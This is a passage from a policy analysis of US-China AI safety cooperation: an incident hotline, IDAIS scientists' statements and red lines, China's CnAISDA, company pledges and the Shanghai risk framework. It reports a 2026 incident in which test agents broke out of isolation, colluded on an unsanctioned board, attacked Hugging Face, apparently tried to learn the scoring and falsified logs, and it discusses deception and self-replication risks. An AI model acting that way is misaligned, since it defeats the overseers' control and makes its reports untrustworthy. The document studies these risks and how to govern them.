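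Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents fall into two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government receiving a warning needs to know at once which kind it faces. Shared terms would help, because the usual Chinese term for AI safety also means AI security, and a hurried translation could confuse the two.

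Response levels would replace a single threshold with a scale. At the lowest level, technical staff might exchange a notice by the next working day, while an event affecting nuclear command systems would go straight to the two presidents, as Sisson recommends. Chinese officials already sort domestic cyber incidents into four grades by the damage done, under the 2025 measures. The weakness of any such scale is that someone has to grade the incident early, when little is known about it. An intrusion that seems minor on the first day may turn out to involve hundreds of agents.

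### Who sends the warning, and who answers

He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue. In its statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the Commerce Ministry did not say whether their offices will also run the channel, and neither side has named anyone else to run it. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the hotline's value would depend on who sits at each end and whether the text defines an incident.

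Triolo expects the job to need dedicated technical staff, housed either in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Xiao is more cautious about what the governments can manage. She describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand frontier models while officials hold the power to act in a crisis, and she suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. This modest plan could begin soon and would give an American official a named contact and phone number at the Chinese internet regulator or industry ministry. However, with several contact points, staff at each could assume that another had passed the message on.

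The receiving office then has to decide whether to believe the warning. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November that, if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Calling the intrusion an accident would not be enough, since an attacker would say the same. Technical details that the victim can check in its own records, such as the times of entry and the addresses the agents used, would be more persuasive, but a government might withhold them for fear of exposing secrets.

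Kahn doubts that a warning would do much against a system that had escaped. He imagines an AI that hacks banks and copies itself to servers around the world, so that nobody can stop it without shutting down large parts of the internet. A warning might give the other country time to protect its banks, but it would not remove the copies. This is a fair objection to the channel as a defence against loss of control, but it has less force against the channel's other purpose of keeping an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

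### The Hugging Face intrusion with a Chinese victim

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents also falsified logs to hide their activity.

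The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it then moved to contain them.

If the agents had broken into a similar Chinese platform, and everyone had learned the same facts on the same dates, the platform would have known of the break-in by 16 July at the latest. If the damage was serious enough to fall under the 2025 measures, the provincial internet regulator would have heard within four hours of the discovery. Washington could not have told Beijing the cause before 20 July, nine days after the attack began, because OpenAI did not yet know it. For at least four days, Beijing could have faced a large, coordinated intrusion with forged logs, an apparent American origin and no explanation.

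Even the 20th is only right if OpenAI told the federal government at once. If it had waited until California's deadline, the date would have been 4 August, and it is doubtful that the incident met California's definition. The Hugging Face breach also came to light fairly quickly, whereas Al-Sayed notes that some of the year's other breaches took months to come to light.

A channel for questions as well as warnings would have worked better here. Beijing could have asked on 16 July whether an American laboratory was running agents against outside systems, and Washington could have asked the few companies capable of it. OpenAI might then have searched its own records sooner. Bessent's description covers only a government's reports on its own models, so it would be useful to add an agreed right to ask questions, with a deadline for answers.

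The country that receives a warning may also be able to help the country that sends it. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the real incident, although this didn't require a government channel because anyone can download the model.

### What earlier hotlines did in a crisis

The United States and China have had direct lines for decades, but China has often not answered them during crises. The two countries set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week.

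On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese airfield. For hours, senior Chinese officials did not answer calls from US diplomats. The two sides resolved the crisis through ordinary diplomacy, and China released the 24 crew members after 11 days, when the American ambassador delivered a letter of regret.

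The two countries' defence ministries later opened their own telephone link, which also failed in February 2023. After a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Diplomats were still talking, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had spoken to Wang Yi the day before the shootdown. Beijing had already suspended several military exchanges in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two presidents did not pledge to restore them, including phone links between operational commanders, until November 2023 (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

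The equipment worked in these cases. Chinese officials probably stayed silent because nobody below the top leadership could speak before the leaders had agreed on a position, and because refusing a call was a way to show anger. Chinese officials have also argued that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, and so may encourage them to do it.

A government would have less reason to refuse an AI warning than Beijing had to refuse these calls. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, Washington wanted to talk while Beijing felt wronged, and answering could look like a concession. A government that reports an accident caused by a model from one of its own companies is admitting a fault and offering useful information. This advantage disappears if the accident has already done serious damage or happens during a dispute over Taiwan.

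The record therefore supports using written notices rather than telephone calls. A message that gives the time, the affected systems and the addresses to block is useful even if nobody replies, and a technician can act on it without the leadership's permission. Exchanging minor notices every month would also help, because staff would quickly realise if the other side went quiet. The militaries have begun to build a habit of regular contact. Their crisis communication working group met for the fourth time in November 2026, according to Global Times (2026).

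The precedent closest in subject matter is less encouraging. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed to set up a hotline for problems that arose when one country asked the other for help with cybercrime. The hotline belonged to a ministerial dialogue that lapsed within a few years. The AI incident channel also belongs to a dialogue. To survive a break in the talks, it will need staff with standing orders to keep sending and reading messages.

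## Unofficial dialogues among scientists and policy experts

In September 2024, two years before Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice asked governments to set up incident reporting and a global contingency plan for severe AI accidents. The presidents' advisers may have got the idea elsewhere, since crisis lines are an old tool and many people had suggested one for AI. But the scientists went further than the officials later did, describing in some detail what a safety agreement might contain.

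### Inside a Track 2 meeting

Who funds a Track 2 meeting affects how far outsiders trust its results. The Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. This policy counters the suspicion that companies are paying for mild recommendations, but it does not show who does fund the forum. Each meeting has local partners, which have included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both receive public money, so the Chinese state probably pays part of the cost of meetings held in China.

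Invitations depend heavily on personal networks. Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, convened the first IDAIS meeting together with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. People who already worry about advanced AI are the most likely to be invited and to accept. Staff of Chinese state institutions usually need their employer's permission to travel abroad, so an institution can keep someone away without publicly refusing.

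Many closed meetings follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Concordia AI and its partners used the rule for a July 2025 workshop in Shanghai on AI crises. The rule protects speakers from being named in the press, but it doesn't stop a colleague from privately telling a ministry what they said.

Participants draft their statements quickly. In London in April 2026 they drafted and signed one within three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The organisers probably arrive with a draft, since the text is long, technical and in two languages. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes both versions, which do not always match. The English version has trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while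 the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like a translation error. It does little harm in a scientists' appeal, but a similar error in an agreement with numerical thresholds could start a dispute.

Participants in IDAIS meetings don't have to sign the resulting statements. Tsinghua AIR reported that more than 20 experts attended the first meeting and only some of them signed. IDAIS statements can be bolder than official communiqués because a scientist who objects can leave, whereas a diplomat can hold up the text over one sentence. However, the "consensus" in an IDAIS statement covers only the people who signed it.

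The organisers then take the text to officials. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The announcement names none of the officials, and hosts are usually polite to famous visitors, so the reported enthusiasm is weak evidence that they agreed with the statement.

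Geoffrey Hinton's visit to Shanghai in July 2025 is better evidence of access. Hinton, a Nobel laureate and IDAIS signatory, and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and one of the Politburo's 24 members, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Hinton also met a vice-minister of science and technology. The official accounts of both meetings mention safety but not which risks the participants discussed.

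### The five IDAIS statements

Accounts of IDAIS often describe a progression from general warnings to specific proposals. The table shows what each meeting added.

| Meeting | Main worry | Main new request |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Registration, outside audits and shutdown procedures |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Five named red lines |
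| Venice, September 2024 | Governments unprepared for a catastrophe | Proof of safety before release, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | Red lines that others can verify, and systems designed to be safe |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Legally fixed thresholds for testing and delay, and limits on access |

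The Oxford statement, released on 31 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, was already fairly specific. The four conveners signed it, as did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhang HongJiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the American physicist Max Tegmark. The full text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories asked governments to require registration of models above a set level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres, track incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. They wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also called for red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, but did not say what the lines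 should be.

The Beijing meeting supplied them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

- **Replication or improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
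- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or ability to cross any of the other lines.

The rule on deception protects the tests for the other four, because a model that can hide its abilities would pass them all. The list's weakness is its use of vague words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which a regulator would have to turn into measurements. The proposed enforcement was much tougher than these definitions, since a country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets for its AI.

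Hinton signed this statement, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the Chinese government on AI governance. The signatories also included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Their companies would have to obey the red lines, but an individual's signature does not commit a company.

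In Venice the scientists turned to how a developer might prove that a model is safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed that states set early-warning thresholds somewhat below the red lines. If a new model did unusually well on tests of weapons-related biology, for example, but stayed under the threshold, its developer would need to do only limited further testing. Above the threshold, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. The state could also forbid further training or release until independent experts approved the case. Monitoring would continue after release.

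The Venice signatories also wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and funds for research on verification. They asked only that the funds grow to a "significant fraction" of world spending on AI research, instead of the third of research budgets requested earlier. Bengio, Yao, Hinton, Russell, Fu and Xue signed, along with Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Another signatory, Ong Chen Hui, was a senior official at Singapore's government agency for media and digital industries, so on a strict definition the meeting was Track 1.5.

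The Shanghai statement of July 2025 warned that some AI systems already had both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Earlier texts had treated the dangers as mostly in the future, according to Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. The statement called for safety evaluations and monitoring before and after release, research into systems that are safe by design, and verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards. Its proposed red lines concern what a system does, while most of the Beijing ones concern what it can do. Behaviour is easier to observe than capability, but a system may break a rule about behaviour before anyone can enforce it.

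IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Hinton, Yao, Bengio, Russell and Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, among the signatories. The list also includes Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state institute that helps to run the Chinese companies' safety pledges. Their signatures matter more for Chinese policy than another famous professor's would, because they draft standards as part of their daily work.

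The London statement is the longest and most practical. Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, Russell and other researchers signed it. They predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and asked states, above all the United States and China, to recognise this as a common threat. Under their proposal, governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and write them into a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Verified defenders would get early access so they could fix flaws before attackers found them, and developers would check the identity of people who use the most dangerous models.

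On biology, the signatories asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and for tiered oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. They wanted developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to remove high-risk biological knowledge from the training data. They acknowledged that removing this knowledge would not work for long on its own, but said it might slow the spread of dangerous abilities while developers work on stronger protections.

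The London text retreats from the Beijing statement on cyberattacks. The Beijing signatories had wanted no AI system to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Two years later, many of the same people wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that some damage was now likely. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, appears only near the end as a future risk. The narrower focus suits governments better, since neither the US nor the Chinese government wants terrorists to have these tools. Less than a month later, Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, though the release of Mythos could explain both his remarks and the scientists' choice of subject.

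Many IDAIS signatories also joined a broader appeal in September 2025 for an international agreement on red lines. The appeal called for the red lines to be in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. By early December 2026, the United States and China had not reached such an agreement.

### Policy and security dialogues

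Most unofficial talks on AI with China are less public than IDAIS and focus more on military and diplomatic questions. The longest-running is probably the dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which began in 2019. Fu Ying led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general, led the American side in the early years. In essays published in 2020, they discussed placing some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons and keeping humans in charge of the use of force.

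The two institutions later produced a modest but useful shared glossary of AI terms. The governments still had to agree on such terms in 2026. A glossary is a realistic product for such a group because experts can finish it without anyone's authority, and officials can use it without admitting where it came from.

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had held their own meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the talks, and the American, British and Chinese governments knew of them. Company staff can say what safety tests their employers run, which retired diplomats can't, but they also have more secrets to protect.

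Some groups have a narrower subject. The Shanghai workshop of July 2025 covered early warning and crisis coordination, more than a year before the presidents discussed the same subject. Its hosts included Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and two Tsinghua centres. A biosecurity dialogue with participants from at least 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, has had a working group on AI and biology since May 2024. In 2025, Zeng Yi and the Cambridge scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh launched AIR Net (2025), an international network for research on AI development and governance. Chinese researchers also take part in Singapore's scientific exchanges, which produced the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026).

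Concordia AI's count of eight Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogue series is still the most useful baseline, but it stops in May 2024. Adding later groups would make the total inaccurate, because some are networks or single workshops and others may overlap with series already counted. Since only two of the eight dealt mainly with frontier AI safety, an organiser who wants to influence Chinese developers may gain more by bringing engineers into an existing dialogue than by starting a new one.

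### What scientists achieved in the Cold War

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, a co-host of the Venice meeting, so a favorable comparison is to be expected. The comparison is still worth testing because historians can now trace how some of Pugwash's ideas reached government.

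The clearest example comes from negotiations over a nuclear test ban. In the early 1960s, the United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to check whether suspicious tremors were secret underground tests, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, unmanned seismic stations that would record tremors automatically. In December, Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea, offering John F. Kennedy three such stations and a few inspections a year. The two sides could not agree on the number of inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests or include the stations.

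Their influence on missile defence was slower. In the mid-1960s, American scientists told Soviet colleagues that defences against missiles would push the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders at first found this absurd, since defence seemed obviously good, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such systems. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits the scientists with part of this change. The defences' high cost and poor performance also contributed, and nobody can measure precisely how much each factor mattered.

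Evangelista's explanation is relevant to China. In a centralised state, outsiders struggle to reach decision-makers, but few people can block an idea once it reaches the leader. The Soviet participants had official approval to attend and reported to their government, so they were less independent than their American colleagues but more useful as messengers.

China's record in Pugwash shows that participation in such dialogues can lapse. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first conference in 1957, but Chinese scientists stayed away from the early 1960s until the mid-1980s. The Pugwash scientists also had an advantage over those in today's AI dialogues, because they were advising governments that owned the weapons. Private companies build most frontier AI, so persuading a government is only the first step.

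### The US-China nuclear dialogues

A closer but less encouraging precedent is the series of talks on nuclear strategy that the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, held regularly with Chinese partners from about 2004 to 2019. The talks were Track 1.5 because serving officials and military officers attended. A Pentagon agency paid for the American side. The sponsors hoped that these unofficial meetings would lead to regular official talks.

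David Santoro and Robert Gromoll reviewed the series for the Pacific Forum in 2020. They found that it had improved American understanding of Chinese nuclear thinking and was worth continuing, but that it had not led to the sustained official dialogue Washington wanted. Santoro helped run the talks and had reason to defend them, which makes his admission of their main failure more credible. The series stalled in 2019 after the Trump administration withdrew funding.

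When a similar group met again in Shanghai in March 2024, Chinese participants told the Americans that Beijing would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, Reuters reported. The assurance is useful, but no one can rely on it. China's arsenal had meanwhile grown quickly, and there is no evidence that 15 years of talks slowed its growth.

A parallel series of dialogues between a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control produced a bilingual glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008, much as Brookings and Tsinghua later did for AI. The nuclear glossary did not lead to limits on nuclear weapons, most likely because China had far fewer of them than the United States and saw little benefit in discussing them openly. Beijing may also see little benefit in discussing AI openly as long as it thinks Chinese models are behind.

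### Doubts about the Chinese participants

Sceptics suspect that Chinese participants merely repeat their government's position. Some clearly do so in public. At a Shanghai forum described by Tsinghua I-AIIG, a speaker from the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, a body close to the Foreign Ministry, said little that foreigners would learn from. The speaker called cooperation the only correct choice and offered to organise more expert dialogues.

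The IDAIS statements differ from Beijing's usual themes, which in 2025, according to Concordia AI, were governance centred on the United Nations and help for developing countries. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London texts don't mention a leading role for the United Nations or US export controls, Beijing's main grievance. They do include requests that would be awkward for China, such as international audits as a condition of market access. The London signatories considered delays especially important for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Since leading Chinese companies publish many of their best models with open weights, delays would affect them heavily. Chinese scientists who only wanted to please Beijing would be unlikely to choose these demands, though their willingness to sign may also mean that Beijing didn't expect the demands to have any effect.

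It is harder to show whether these people have any influence. Organisers can cite their meetings with senior officials and the posts that signatories hold. Xue, Zeng and Yao are all among CnAISDA's leaders, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development and has an interest in finding such signals.

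In July 2026, Xi spoke of losing control of AI, which a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* described as his first known mention of that risk specifically in relation to AI. The contributor doubted that China's leaders share the scientists' worry about alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match its designers' intentions. "Human control" can also mean protecting human judgement and power in a society full of AI. The scientists have evidently gained access to Xi's subordinates and perhaps influenced the vocabulary officials use, but this does not prove that they changed Xi's mind.

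Critics also worry that China uses the talks to collect information. The risk depends on the subject. Discussing whether AI should be able to copy itself reveals almost nothing, but explaining how an American laboratory gets a model to produce dangerous biological information could help someone do the same. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, identifies verification methods and shared protocols as among the more suitable subjects, because work on them is less likely to strengthen a rival or expose secrets. Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum, which organises such dialogues, so the paper is close to an organiser's reply to the critics.

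Dong makes a compatible proposal from the Chinese side in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua's security centre. Scientists from both countries would decide which capabilities need testing and how outsiders could check the results without seeing trade secrets or a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This would limit what either side could steal. Each side would still learn how the other thinks about AI risk, which is one of the main reasons for holding the talks.

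## How safety ideas reach Chinese rules, institutes and companies

Several of the Chinese scientists who signed the IDAIS statements also run institutes or advise ministries, so they can act on foreign ideas as well as discuss them. In February 2025 some of them launched CnAISDA, China's version of an AI safety institute. Its founding is probably the best-documented case of a foreign example leading to a new Chinese institution.

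### CnAISDA, an institute that faces abroad

Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. According to Singer and colleagues, the news made a group of well-connected Chinese experts want one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after remarks by the American physicist Max Tegmark. A month later the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without saying which risks it should cover. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutes and websites, apparently bidding to become the national institute.

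Concern about AI was one motive for creating CnAISDA. Another was that foreign AI safety institutes were forming an international network to share research and run joint tests, and China was not in it. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described CnAISDA as China's way of joining international discussions. CnAISDA's founders presented it at a side event of the Paris AI summit, and its website was at first only in English.

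CnAISDA has eight founding institutions, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). They are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two institutes under the industry ministry. One of these, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models and drafts standards. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had little record in AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to advocate industrial growth. By bringing competing institutions into one association, the government avoided choosing a winner. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister,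 became the association's public voice.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has no known power to test or license models. In October 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, although an official of the National Development and Reform Commission had confirmed that the government backed it. By comparison, Britain's AI safety institute was founded with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. No later figures for CnAISDA are public.

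Most of CnAISDA's visible work consists of meetings. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, China's main AI gathering. At the same conference a year later, it brought more than 70 people to a closed workshop on testing and standards, including members of British, American, Singaporean and Indian delegations. Andrew Yao described Tsinghua's work on automated tests for frontier models, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is. The member institutions do the testing under their own names, so CnAISDA's contribution is to give foreigners a single point of contact.

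CnAISDA's launch document borrows from the unofficial dialogues, more clearly in its English text than in its Chinese one. The English text calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Yao and Xue Lan had signed a proposal for such thresholds in Venice five months earlier. The Chinese text keeps the red lines but replaces the thresholds with a call for early warning about dangerous systems. This wording is weaker because anyone can give a warning without measuring whether a model has reached a threshold. It may just be a loose translation, but it is the version Chinese officials would have read.

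### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge

Company pledges are a better test of borrowing because both texts are public and cover the same topics. By May 2024, 16 companies had agreed to a common set of promises (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese one, although the organisers had approached others (Singer, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, 2025). Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025).

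In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance's cloud business and the three Chinese companies on the Seoul list. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was on neither list.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Alliance pledge |
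|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risk before release and, where appropriate, before and during training; have insiders and outsiders probe for severe threats | Red-team models before release or update; give priority to reliability in fields such as health care, finance and law |
| Thresholds | Say at what point a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain why, and check for breaches | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
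| Halting | Do not develop or release a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | No clause |
| Publication | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and report on how it works | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities and limits |
| Open-source models | No specific clause | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |

Singer concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. Shared items such as red-teaming are weak evidence, since almost any drafter would include them. Signatories of both texts promise to use AI to solve society's greatest problems, which is stronger evidence because it is an odd promise to find in a safety pledge. Both texts also call for companies to describe what a model can do, what it can't, and where people should use it.

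The Chinese drafters left out the most demanding part of the Seoul pledge, which bars companies from releasing a dangerous model if its safeguards do not work well enough. Under the alliance's pledge, a company could find that its model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, apply whatever safeguards its own procedures require, and release the model even if those safeguards worked poorly. Singer suggests that such red lines may have looked too restrictive because the government wanted AI to revive the economy and was anxious not to repeat its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic.

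The pledge may still matter as a preview of regulation. The alliance's working groups made recommendations and wrote an earlier pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer traces China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work. CnAISDA reissued the December pledge at the 2025 World AI Conference with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was missing from the second, according to AI Frontiers.

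### What the signatories have published

None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments met the deadline for publishing a safety framework. In March 2025, shortly after the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed all three among the signatories that had not published one. It also listed Nvidia and the French developer Mistral, so companies outside China missed the deadline too. AI Frontiers reported that, as of October, no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments.

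The most recent broad review is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no published framework, and all three received an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders. Six months earlier, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had given Z.ai a D+ and the other two a D. Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for risk assessment also fell, so the lower grades do not prove that the three Chinese companies had become less careful. Zeng Yi, one of the people behind CnAISDA, sat on the panel, which makes it harder to dismiss the grades as a foreign view of China.

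The 2026 index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line. Reviewers could compare the new promises with the old ones because these companies had published frameworks, but they had nothing to compare for the Chinese companies.

A company can test its models without publishing a framework. The reviewers thought that Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against their users' intentions, and that Z.ai had some arrangements for responding to incidents. CAICT also runs safety assessments. In November 2025 it published the full results of its security tests on coding models for the first time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In 2026 it invited companies to register for a new round, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety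 Evaluations*, so a developer that expects a bad result can presumably choose not to take part.

The clearest sign of changed conduct came from Z.ai in August 2026. It launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Delaying the weights has a commercial cost for a developer of open-weight models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model was nearly as good at hacking as American ones and had found flaws in the Linux kernel, a core part of much of the world's software. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

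Both steps resemble the IDAIS London statement's requests for delayed releases and a head start for defenders. But Anthropic had already restricted its Mythos model for much the same reason, so Z.ai could have been copying a competitor rather than responding to the statement. As of June, Z.ai had not published a threshold in advance, so outsiders can't tell what result would have led it to withhold the weights permanently. It acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

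### The Shanghai framework

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets out how a developer should identify severe risks, choose thresholds, test a model against them and decide what to do with the result. The companies have not written a document of this kind.

The framework uses two lines for each risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an unacceptable level of danger. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where its developer can release it and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and limit who can use the model. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both. For example, if a model crossed the yellow line because it gave a novice better instructions for growing a dangerous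 virus than an ordinary web search would, the developer might restrict biological questions to approved laboratories and test again.

The two organisations applied the method to Chinese and foreign models and found none past a red line. They placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because the models were good at changing people's minds. They could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone on self-replication or deception, but no model reached it on cyberattacks. The laboratory ran tests with Inspect, a program written by the British AI safety institute. According to AI Frontiers, little earlier Chinese work had dealt with risks such as strategic deception.

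The foreign influence on the framework is easy to see. It includes the halting rule that the Chinese companies' pledge lacks, and its pairing of red lines with earlier warning levels matches the Beijing and Venice statements of 2024. Both organisations also had ties to IDAIS. However, the framework is voluntary, and a research institute can't make Alibaba or DeepSeek follow it.

Concordia AI has continued to test models. A May 2026 brief listed in its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. If the Shanghai framework were governing what Chinese companies release, results like these should have led to some announced restrictions. The delayed release of GLM-5.3's weights is the only prominent example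 so far.

### Loss of control in national rules

The national AI Safety Governance Framework carries more official weight. Its publisher is TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework isn't binding, but it indicates which standards and rules may come next.

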